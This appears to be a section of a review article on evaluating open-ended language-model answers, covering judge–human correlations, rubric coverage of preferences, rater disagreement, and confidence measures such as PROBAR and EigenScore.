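Jiang and colleagues used the ratings to test three kinds of automatic score. With each of 56 language models, they scored an answer higher if its text was more predictable to the model. They also tested six reward models and four versions of a model judge, and compared every score with the average human rating. Over all 750 answers, the average correlations were 0.36 for language models, 0.33 for reward models and 0.31 for judges.

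They then looked for answers of similar quality. One method, Tukey's fences, removes answers whose average rating is unusually high or low. If Q₁ and Q₃ mark the bottom and top quarters of the ratings, it keeps answers between

Q₁ − k(Q₃ − Q₁) and Q₃ + k(Q₃ − Q₁).

The strictest setting, k = 0.5, kept 598 answers. The correlation for the GPT-4o judge fell from 0.434 to 0.277, and other scores fell too. Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are poorly calibrated to human ratings when answers are similarly good. They use "calibrated" to mean correlated with the ratings.

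However, removing the best and worst answers lowers a correlation even if the judge is just as accurate as before. The differences in quality become smaller while the judge's errors stay the same size. A standard formula estimates the effect:

new correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²),

where r is the original correlation and u is the standard deviation of the human ratings after the selection, divided by the standard deviation before it. Jiang and colleagues make no such correction. If the average ratings followed a normal distribution, the strictest fences would reduce their standard deviation to about 0.69 of its original value, which gives the predictions in the last column.

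| Source of the score | All 750 answers | 598 similar answers | Expected from the narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, predictability | 0.364 | 0.266 | 0.26 |
| Tulu 3 reward model | 0.462 | 0.351 | 0.34 |
| Skywork reward model | 0.386 | 0.239 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o judge, overall quality | 0.434 | 0.277 | 0.31 |

The narrower range could therefore explain all of the fall for two of these scores and most of it for the other two. These predictions are rough, partly because the formula is for Pearson correlations and the paper may have used Spearman correlations, which are based on ranks. Its text describes the first kind and its table captions the second. The true effect may also be larger, because the real ratings included more extreme values than a normal distribution would. At k = 2, the fences removed 19 answers, compared with about one for a normal distribution.

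The paper's other selection methods support this explanation. Some chose the most similar answers within each request, and others chose from all requests together. The ranges below cover the methods when each kept 40% of the answers.

| Average correlation | All answers | Most similar within each request | Most similar overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.36 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.15–0.27 |
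| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.28–0.33 | 0.10–0.16 |
| Model judges | 0.31 | 0.21–0.24 | 0.09–0.12 |

Selecting within each request keeps the differences between requests, so it narrows the overall range less. With this selection, the correlations fell only for the judges and, slightly, for the reward models. The drop for the judges is some evidence that they handle fine distinctions poorly, but that evidence is much weaker than the overall figures suggest.

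To study disagreement, Jiang and colleagues selected the answers whose ratings had the highest entropy. For the top 120, the correlation fell to 0.17 for language models but only to 0.29 for both reward models and judges. For the top 30, all three correlations were close to zero, but a correlation based on 30 answers has a margin of error of about ±0.36. The result also depends on how disagreement is defined. When the researchers used the share of raters outside the majority, the reward models' correlation was 0.36 on 120 answers and 0.38 on 30, slightly higher than on the full set. The findings are therefore less consistent across methods than the paper claims.

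High disagreement also keeps an answer's average quality rating from being very high or very low. If readers divide evenly among all five ratings, for example, the average must be 3.

For pairs, the researchers defined disagreement as

1 − (votes for the more popular answer + half the ties) / all votes.

This gives 0.48 for a 13 to 12 split and 0.04 for a 24 to 1 split. Correlations fell again among the more disputed pairs, where the human scores would also be closer together.

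Using correlation here has a more basic problem. Jiang and colleagues want reward models to reflect that several answers can be equally good. A model could do this by giving such answers nearly equal scores, but those scores would have little or no correlation with the small remaining differences in human ratings. A better test would compare the gaps between a model's scores for answers that readers rate alike with the gaps for answers that readers rate differently.

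### How much of a preference fits into written criteria?

Better rubrics might make grading more reliable, but readers may like things that no rubric mentions. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of people's shared preferences a set of written criteria can capture. Its dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields, including fiction, humour, mathematics and academic research. The judgements were decisions people had already made, such as upvoting a story or giving a paper a prize.

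For each kind of decision, the researchers built three predictors:

- **Programs**, which check features such as the way a story is divided into paragraphs.
- **Programs and written criteria**, where a model judge applies the criteria. One criterion for stories is that the rhythm holds when someone reads them aloud.
- **A full model**, trained on the texts and people's decisions, with the criteria available to it as well.

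They used AUROC again, this time to measure how well each predictor ranks preferred texts above the others. Guessing scores 0.5, so the share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is

(AUROC with criteria − 0.5) / (AUROC of the full model − 0.5).

For upvotes on WritingPrompts stories, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Counting only the part of each score above 0.5, the share is 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, but even longer rubrics would probably not help much, because the researchers estimated a ceiling of 0.668.

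Part of the full model's lead may come from clues unrelated to quality. Spangher and colleagues report that its score fell from 0.79 towards 0.73 as they controlled for more of these clues. With 0.73 in the formula, the criteria's share would be about 72%.

The criteria captured expert choices better than crowd choices. For experts' best-of lists of stories, the criteria did as well as the full model. For academic papers, they captured 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes and 58% of what it could predict about citations. The gap between the criteria and the full model tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision (correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks).

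This doesn't necessarily mean that experts follow written standards. Their selections were often the hardest to predict, and a full model that has learned little about experts' taste can't predict their selections much better than the criteria can.

Preferences in humour were easier to put into words than the researchers expected. Criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in upvotes on a Reddit joke forum. But one of the strongest criteria, "virality/shareability", requires the judge to guess how popular a joke will be, which a comedian could hardly check. Programs captured only about a third as much as the criteria did, the lowest proportion of any field.

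These percentages describe only preferences that people share and a model can predict. Spangher and colleagues exclude personal taste and random variation, so even a rubric that captured 100% of these shared preferences might not predict what a particular reader likes.

### Experts, crowds and model judges

Experts don't always agree on good writing. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), literary experts rated six very short stories in Spanish. They gave the highest ratings to two stories by an experienced author, but their scores for those stories varied widely. They agreed more on the two lowest-rated stories. Six stories are too few to establish a general rule, but it seems plausible that experts agree more easily on what fails than on what is best. If so, graders would be more reliable at judging whether answers are adequate than at ranking the good ones.

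Agreement can be higher when the rating scale is more specific. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* describes a 2024 scale for psychological depth. Human raters using it had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72. The average correlation between people and models was 0.51, with a high of 0.68 for empathy. Alpha and correlation measure different things, so the difference between 0.72 and 0.51 doesn't measure exactly how far the models fall short. More recently, researchers compared three model judges, including Gemini 3 Flash, with human annotators on 200 stories and found fair to moderate agreement.

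Agreement among model judges is often much higher, but it doesn't show that they would agree with critics. *SAGE* (2026), a method for grading the literary quality of stories, reports agreement of over 94% between two model judges. Its rankings also matched critical opinion on 13 of 15 pairs of stories with established reputations. That is better than chance, but the models' training data may have included critics' opinions of these stories. On a set of 100 stories, the method did not reliably distinguish classic fiction from pulp.

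*LitReview Arena* (2026) compared model judges with experts on reviews of academic literature. Pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time on overall usefulness. Two model judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every criterion, even where their agreement with the experts was low. The researchers suspect that the judges share a preference for polished writing and give too little weight to whether the cited sources support the claims.

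Crowd workers don't necessarily grade more like experts than model judges do. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), model judges agreed with experts more than the crowd's median rating did on the coherence, consistency and relevance of summaries. The crowd workers' most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' varied. On fluency, both the crowd and the judges agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. A low correlation with Infinity-Chat's crowd ratings therefore doesn't show how well a model would match experienced editors.

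### Averaging readers or keeping them apart

The main argument for averaging is that a single rating is unreliable. If readers' errors are independent, averaging 25 ratings reduces the typical error to a fifth. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends having people rate some items twice to measure their consistency. It uses differences of 15 and 30 points on a 100-point scale as thresholds for inconsistency. If a reader gives a story 80 on Monday and 40 on Friday, neither number is strong evidence of a lasting taste, and averaging them loses little. An average also suits a decision that affects everyone, such as which story to print in a school anthology.

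But averaging removes real differences in taste along with the errors, as with the cartoon caption that four readers in ten loved and four disliked. *PEBS* similarly criticizes reward models trained on pooled ratings for fitting an average rater who may not resemble any actual person.

Modelling each reader separately requires much more data, since three ratings are a poor guide to anyone's taste. Partial pooling is a compromise that starts with the group's pattern and moves towards the individual's as more of that person's ratings come in. It can correct for a reader who scores everything low without treating every odd rating as a sign of unusual taste.

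A reward model can also predict the whole distribution of ratings instead of a single number. The model in *Diffusion Reward Models* predicted more than one peak for 63% of replies that received both low and high helpfulness ratings. But it did the same for 38% of replies whose ratings differed by no more than one point, so predicting more than one peak is only weak evidence that readers disagree.

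Whichever method they prefer, developers should keep each rating and a record of which reader gave it. They can calculate an average from the ratings later, but nobody could tell from the caption's average of 3 alone that four readers were enthusiastic about it.

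## Two proposals for measuring confidence without a single right answer

A grade from a reader or a model judge can show whether an answer is any good, which agreement between samples doesn't. In *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) sample several answers, ask a judge whether each one is adequate, and use the share that pass as a confidence score. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025), in *Generation space size*, instead compare the range of answers a model might give with the range the request allows.

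### The share of adequate answers

Ilia and Aziz call their score PROBAR, for the probability of adequate responses. With N sampled answers,

PROBAR = number of answers the judge finds adequate / N.

The judge, which can be a person or a model, marks each answer right or wrong. An answer is right if it suits any plausible reading of the request. In the headache example, 18 of the model's 20 answers were right, so PROBAR is 0.9 however the model divides those 18 between acetaminophen and ibuprofen. Unlike Semantic Confidence Aggregation, PROBAR depends on whether the answers are right.

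Ilia and Aziz illustrate the idea with imaginary models that answer the question "What is a date?" In this small version of their example, each model answers four times.

| Model | Answers | Semantic entropy | PROBAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A day on the calendar, a sweet fruit, a romantic meeting, the person you meet | 2 bits | 1 |
| B | A kind of hat, a Greek island, a card game, a unit of weight | 2 bits | 0 |
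| C | A sweet fruit, in four different wordings | 0 bits | 1 |
| D | A kind of hat (three times), a sweet fruit | 0.81 bits | 0.25 |

Models A and B have the same semantic entropy because each gives four answers with different meanings, but all of A's answers are good and all of B's are bad. Model D has fairly low entropy because it keeps making the same mistake.

Semantic entropy is still useful alongside PROBAR. Ilia and Aziz suggest that when both are high, the model can probably give several good answers, but when entropy is high and PROBAR is low, the model probably lacks the knowledge to answer.

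A high PROBAR does not mean that users will get what they wanted. Someone who finds "date" in a recipe wants to know about the fruit, and three of model A's four answers would be useless to them. The score counts an answer as a success if it is adequate under some reading of the question, but the better response to an unclear question is often to ask what the user means.

### Tests on older models and short answers

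Ilia and Aziz tested PROBAR on OPT, a family of base models that Meta released in 2022, in four sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They drew ten samples for each prompt and used three collections:

- **Abg-COQA**: questions about a short passage. In one passage, a girl's mother finds a red book and then a green one, and the question is "What colour was it?" The test set had 123 ambiguous questions and 123 clear ones.
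- **AmbigQA**: 1,070 ambiguous general-knowledge questions.
- **Provo Corpus**: 100 unfinished passages for which the model had to supply the next word. About 40 people had suggested a next word for each passage.

For the questions, the researchers had the model generate a main answer by always choosing the most likely next token, then checked how well each score predicted whether that answer was right. For the passages, they used one of the sampled words as the answer. They compared PROBAR with ordinary entropy, semantic entropy and OPT's own estimate of whether its answer was plausible.

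PROBAR had the highest AUROC in almost every comparison. One exception was the 13-billion-parameter model on AmbigQA, and in one comparison on Abg-COQA the two entropy scores roughly matched it. PROBAR also did better on clear questions, where semantic entropy should work best. Ilia and Aziz think this is because the judge can catch mistakes that a model makes confidently.

They also labelled the answers to 50 Abg-COQA questions by hand. Semantic entropy with human grouping still did worse than PROBAR with its automatic judge, so better grouping would not have closed the gap.

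The comparison gives PROBAR one advantage: its judges were newer models from Mistral, with 12 or 22 billion parameters, so it could use knowledge that OPT lacked. Ilia and Aziz don't test the obvious alternative of having the same judge check only the answer the user would see, so it is hard to know how much the ten samples contribute. There may also be no judge that knows much more than a leading model does.

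The next-word test is even less balanced. To create cases where the model would fail, the researchers gave it a different passage of the same length. The model may be just as certain when continuing the wrong passage, so entropy is unlikely to reveal the problem, while a judge that sees the right passage can detect that the word doesn't fit.

### How good the judge has to be

The judge agreed with the researchers on 76 to 77% of the hand-labelled Abg-COQA answers. The researchers had chosen the judge partly for its performance on those same labels, so it might do slightly worse on new questions.

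The judge was much more lenient on suggested next words, the task closest to continuing a story. The researchers labelled 100 suggested words, and their reported accuracy figures imply that 28 were implausible. The judge rejected only five of those 28. The check covered only ten prompts, but it suggests that a judge may approve almost anything when a request leaves many choices open.

Ilia and Aziz also used the judge to choose an answer. They picked one at random from those it had approved and compared its accuracy with that of the model's usual answer. Accuracy rose from 60% to 63% for the smallest model and from 68% to 74% for the largest, stayed at 72% for another, and fell from 74% to 67% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The average gain was less than one percentage point.

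PROBAR takes a fairly large amount of computation because it needs several answers and a judgement on each, although five samples worked nearly as well as ten. None of the tests involved stories, jokes or opinions, and all the answers were short. Ilia and Aziz say that anyone who applies the score to longer answers should test the judge again. *Why Don't You Know?* tested 16 confidence scores on newer models in 2026, but PROBAR was not one of them. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* says that researchers have largely not tested uncertainty methods on open-ended tasks and long outputs, and that such tasks will probably need new tools.

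Wang and Holmes (2025) propose another approach in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*. They value an answer by its similarity to a hypothetical true response, without requiring an exact match, and illustrate the method on question answering and translation. For stories, this standard has the same weakness as grading against a single reference text.

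### The range a request allows

Yu and colleagues use the term "generation space" for the set of meaningfully different answers that a model might give. They argue that repetitive stories and varied wrong answers to factual questions are two forms of the same problem. The generation space is narrower than the request allows when the stories are repetitive, and wider when the factual answers vary.

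"Write an email" clearly allows more answers than "Write an email to Dan", even though no one can count every acceptable email. Yu and colleagues use such comparisons to build GSSBench, a collection of 9,300 prompt pairs in which one prompt should allow a wider range of answers than the other.

| Kind of pair | Narrower request | Wider request | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | A poem about the moon | Anything that is not a poem about the moon | 500 |
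| Factual | The fastest land animal | Any land animal | 500 |
| Random choice | One of two colours | One of six colours | 500 |
| Added detail | A Python program that converts CSV files to JSON | A Python program | 1,800 |
| Alternatives | An idea for a song | An idea for a song, poem, movie or book | 3,000 |
| Combined requirements | A poem in rhyming couplets, at most eight lines long | A poem | 3,000 |

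A measure passes on a pair if it gives the wider request a higher score, so random guessing would pass half the time. Yu and colleagues tested eight measures on five post-trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, using ten samples per prompt. They gave the six kinds of pair equal weight when averaging the results.

### How EigenScore works

Three of the measures were versions of EigenScore, which other researchers had developed to detect false answers. It turns each of K sampled answers into an embedding, subtracts the average embedding, and then measures how widely the answers spread out around that average:

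EigenScore = (1/K) log det(G + αI).

G is a table of the dot products between the embeddings, I is the identity matrix, and α is a small number that keeps the logarithm defined. The determinant, det, is the product of the amounts of variation in independent directions, so it is large only when the answers differ from one another in many ways.

Suppose two answers have embeddings of length 1, and α is 0.001. The score is −6.9 if the embeddings are identical and −3.8 if their similarity is 0.5. Only differences between scores matter, so a negative score is not a bad sign.

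The original version uses the model's internal state at the end of each answer. A second version averages the internal states over many layers and all the words in the answer, while a third embeds the finished text with a separate model.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Original EigenScore | Averaged internal states | Separate embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
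| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The two newer versions scored between 0.59 and 0.75. The original version and semantic entropy were close to chance. Semantic entropy probably did badly because ten emails usually have ten different meanings, whether or not they are for Dan, so the entropy is near its maximum for both prompts. But for Llama, semantic entropy got 99% of the random-choice pairs right. In those pairs, each answer is a single item that is easy to group.

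Yu and colleagues describe EigenScore as using only the model's internals, but the third version doesn't use them, and every version requires sampled answers. Much of the improvement may therefore come from measuring distances between answers instead of sorting them into groups.

### Is the measure wrong, or the model?

A measure can fail on a pair because it misjudges the model's range, or because the model's range really is wrong. Yu and colleagues write the two errors as

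model's range = range the request allows + model's error

model's range = score + measure's error.

It follows that

score = range the request allows + model's error − measure's error.

The test shows only the combined effect of the two errors. Yu and colleagues assume that the models' errors are small in order to choose the best measure, and that the measure's error is small in order to choose the best model. The first assumption fits poorly with their starting point that models often have the wrong range.

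This matters for the factual pairs, where the version of EigenScore with averaged internal states was right only 28% of the time for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, far below chance. If the model doesn't know the largest river in Kenya, it might guess a different one each time, yet always give the same reply when asked to name any river there. Its range would then be wider for the question with one right answer, and EigenScore would fail the test even though it measured the range correctly.

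The same problem affects the comparison of model sizes. The smallest Qwen model scored higher than the largest on seven of the eight measures (the paper says all eight). This could mean that the smaller model adjusts its range better, or that its range is easier to measure. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by testing the measures on sets of human-written answers whose variety they already know.

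The range of answers a request logically allows may also be a poor guide to how varied the answers should be. A model asked only to "write an email" might sensibly produce the same blank template each time, or ask what the email is about. Someone who asks for an idea for breakfast, lunch or dinner may be happy to get a breakfast idea every time.

*Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* instead proposes estimating the range of valid answers from a sample of people's responses, then checking which parts of that range the model's answers cover. This requires human answers to each request, but it can show which ideas are missing from the model's answers as well as how varied those answers are.

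Answer length could also distort comparisons. A detailed request for an email may produce longer replies than "Write an email", and longer replies have more room to differ. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, argue that studies of variety have overlooked length, and propose an entropy measure that accounts for it.

### Uses and limits of the range

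Yu and colleagues tested whether a wide range could reveal that a request is unclear. On 1,740 real prompts, the version of EigenScore with a separate embedding model was significantly higher on average for unclear prompts in all five models. But for Llama, sorting prompts by this score was right only 56% of the time, about as often as asking GPT-4o to classify them. A statistically significant difference in averages can still be of little use for deciding whether to ask a particular user for clarification.

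They also found that the two newer versions were higher when at least one of a model's ten replies asked for clarification. This link may be partly automatic, because a reply that asks a question is very different from one that attempts an answer, which widens the range.

The measure can also help train a model to give more varied answers. The researchers chose examples for preference training based on how much each answer added to the total EigenScore. A score for variety of wording rose from 0.184 to 0.320, while the average score from a reward model stayed at 0.114. Ordinary preference training raised the reward to 0.126 but left variety of wording unchanged.

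Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure ignores what the answers contain. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a range of one, the correct range for a question with one right answer. In the "date" example, models A and B could have equally wide ranges even though only one has learned what a date is. PROBAR would detect this difference, but it would miss a model that repeats a single good answer to each open request.

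### The same number as a measure of creativity

Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, use high semantic entropy as a sign of creativity, though on a factual question it usually indicates doubt. They argue that when a task has many good solutions, answers with different meanings show how many directions a model can explore.

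The researchers gave models 300 tasks of each of three kinds: solving practical problems with everyday objects, developing research ideas, and writing stories between a given first and last sentence. At each step, the model generated ten possible continuations. The researchers grouped these by meaning, calculated the semantic entropy, and added the model's most likely continuation to the solution. They repeated this until the solution was complete, and a panel of model judges then graded it.

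To check the measure, three people compared how varied three models' ideas were on 50 of the practical problems. Semantic entropy agreed with their majority choices at a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This was only slightly better than embedding similarity, at 0.49. There was no similar check for stories.

| Model | Semantic entropy of story steps | Coherence | Plot completion | Overall grade |
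|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 1.89 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 2.19 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 2.19 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

The two versions of Qwen had the same semantic entropy, but the stories written with reasoning were more coherent and more often completed the plot. Across all three kinds of task, Tan and colleagues found only weak correlations between semantic entropy and the grades. They conclude that the entropy reflects exploration, because if it reflected error, high entropy should go with low grades.

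That is reasonable evidence against treating all variety as error, but it doesn't show that the varied ideas were good. The judges graded only the finished solution, which followed the most likely continuation at every step, not the alternatives that produced the entropy. A model could score well with one sensible continuation and nine foolish ones. Checking all ten for adequacy, as PROBAR does, would separate useful variety from nonsense.

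The measure also had little room to distinguish the better story writers. If the researchers used natural logarithms, ten samples can give an entropy of at most 2.30. Three of the four models scored 2.17 or more, so nearly every continuation they proposed must have formed its own group. More samples, or a measure of how far apart the ideas are, might reveal differences this test missed.

### A story, a joke and an opinion

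The two proposals give different results for the requests that are hardest to score by agreement. Suppose a model answers each of these requests ten times.

| Request | Ten answers | PROBAR | Range compared with what the request allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the lighthouse story | Ten different, coherent continuations | 1.0 | Wide, as it should be |
| Tell me a joke | The scarecrow joke nine times and the atoms joke once | 1.0 | Much too narrow |
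| What do you think of rent caps? | Ten similar, balanced replies, four with an invented figure | 0.6 or 1.0 | Narrow, perhaps deliberately |

For the story, PROBAR doesn't treat ten different continuations as ten guesses, as a measure of agreement mistakenly would. But if the judge accepts any fluent story that fits the prompt, the score will be close to 1 for almost every such request. A model that writes ten publishable stories and one that writes ten dull ones both get 1.0, so the score can't help anyone choose between the stories or the models.

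Stricter requests make the score more useful. For example, Tan and colleagues required each story to lead to a given last sentence. An adequacy check could show which stories did so, but not which of those was best.

A developer could raise the standard from "fits the prompt" to "worth publishing", but then the result would depend on whose taste the judge follows. Suppose 60% of readers like each of the ten stories. If an answer passes when most readers like it, all ten pass and PROBAR is 1.0, although a randomly chosen reader has only a 60% chance of liking the story they get. The average chance that a reader likes an answer, 0.6, would be more informative. But that average would also be 0.6 if everyone liked six of the stories and no one liked the other four, so the developer would still need to record how much readers disagreed.

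Quality and originality can also pull in different directions. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* combines them by taking the harmonic mean of a quality score and the share of short word sequences that don't appear in the model's training data:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality).

A story that scores 0.9 for originality and 0.1 for quality gets a combined score of 0.18, while one that scores 0.5 for both gets 0.5. The combined score therefore penalises original nonsense, which a measure of range alone would reward. However, new word sequences don't guarantee a new plot, and the quality score again depends on a judge.

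For the joke, PROBAR is high because both puns are well formed. The range is more informative because it shows that the model keeps producing the same joke. Neither measure predicts whether an accountant or a ten-year-old will laugh.

For rent caps, the range is misleading if the developer wants balanced answers, because comparing the model with every opinion the request allows would penalize it for being balanced. PROBAR is 1.0 if the judge checks only for balance and 0.6 if it also checks the figures. The difference matters more to the user than either number, because the invented figure is the only clearly wrong part of the reply.

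### What a system could report instead

One number can't cover all of these cases. *Why Don't You Know?* tested 16 scores on a mix of questions with one answer, questions with several answers and unclear questions, and the best score had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.426. On only the questions with one answer, the best score reached 0.644. A system would be more helpful if it told the user three things separately.

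**Is the request open?** If several answers would do, the system could say so and offer alternatives. If the request is unclear, it should ask for clarification. Range measures can provide some evidence, but the 56% accuracy on unclear prompts is too low to rely on. A judge could also examine the request, for example by listing different answers that would satisfy it.

To test whether the factual parts of a reply are sound, the system could check each claim against a source or, if there is no source, measure agreement across samples on that claim alone. This would be slow for a long reply, especially if it required many samples. *U-Space* (2026) describes a method that aims to use a single reply to show where and why uncertainty arises, which could help a system decide which claims to check first.

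The system could predict how much readers' reactions will vary instead of predicting the average reaction, and specify the audience for each prediction. For a joke, it might report that adults in one test group liked the pun but often disagreed about how funny it was. Without ratings from the relevant audience, it should report that the audience's reaction is unknown.

For the lighthouse story, the report could briefly state that many continuations are possible, that there are no factual claims to check, and that readers may prefer different endings. For rent caps, it could state that the 8% figure comes from official statistics, that studies have found different effects on building, and that tenants and owners often weigh security and freedom differently. Users could tell from this report, but not from a confidence of 0.6, which parts of the answer to trust and which to decide for themselves.
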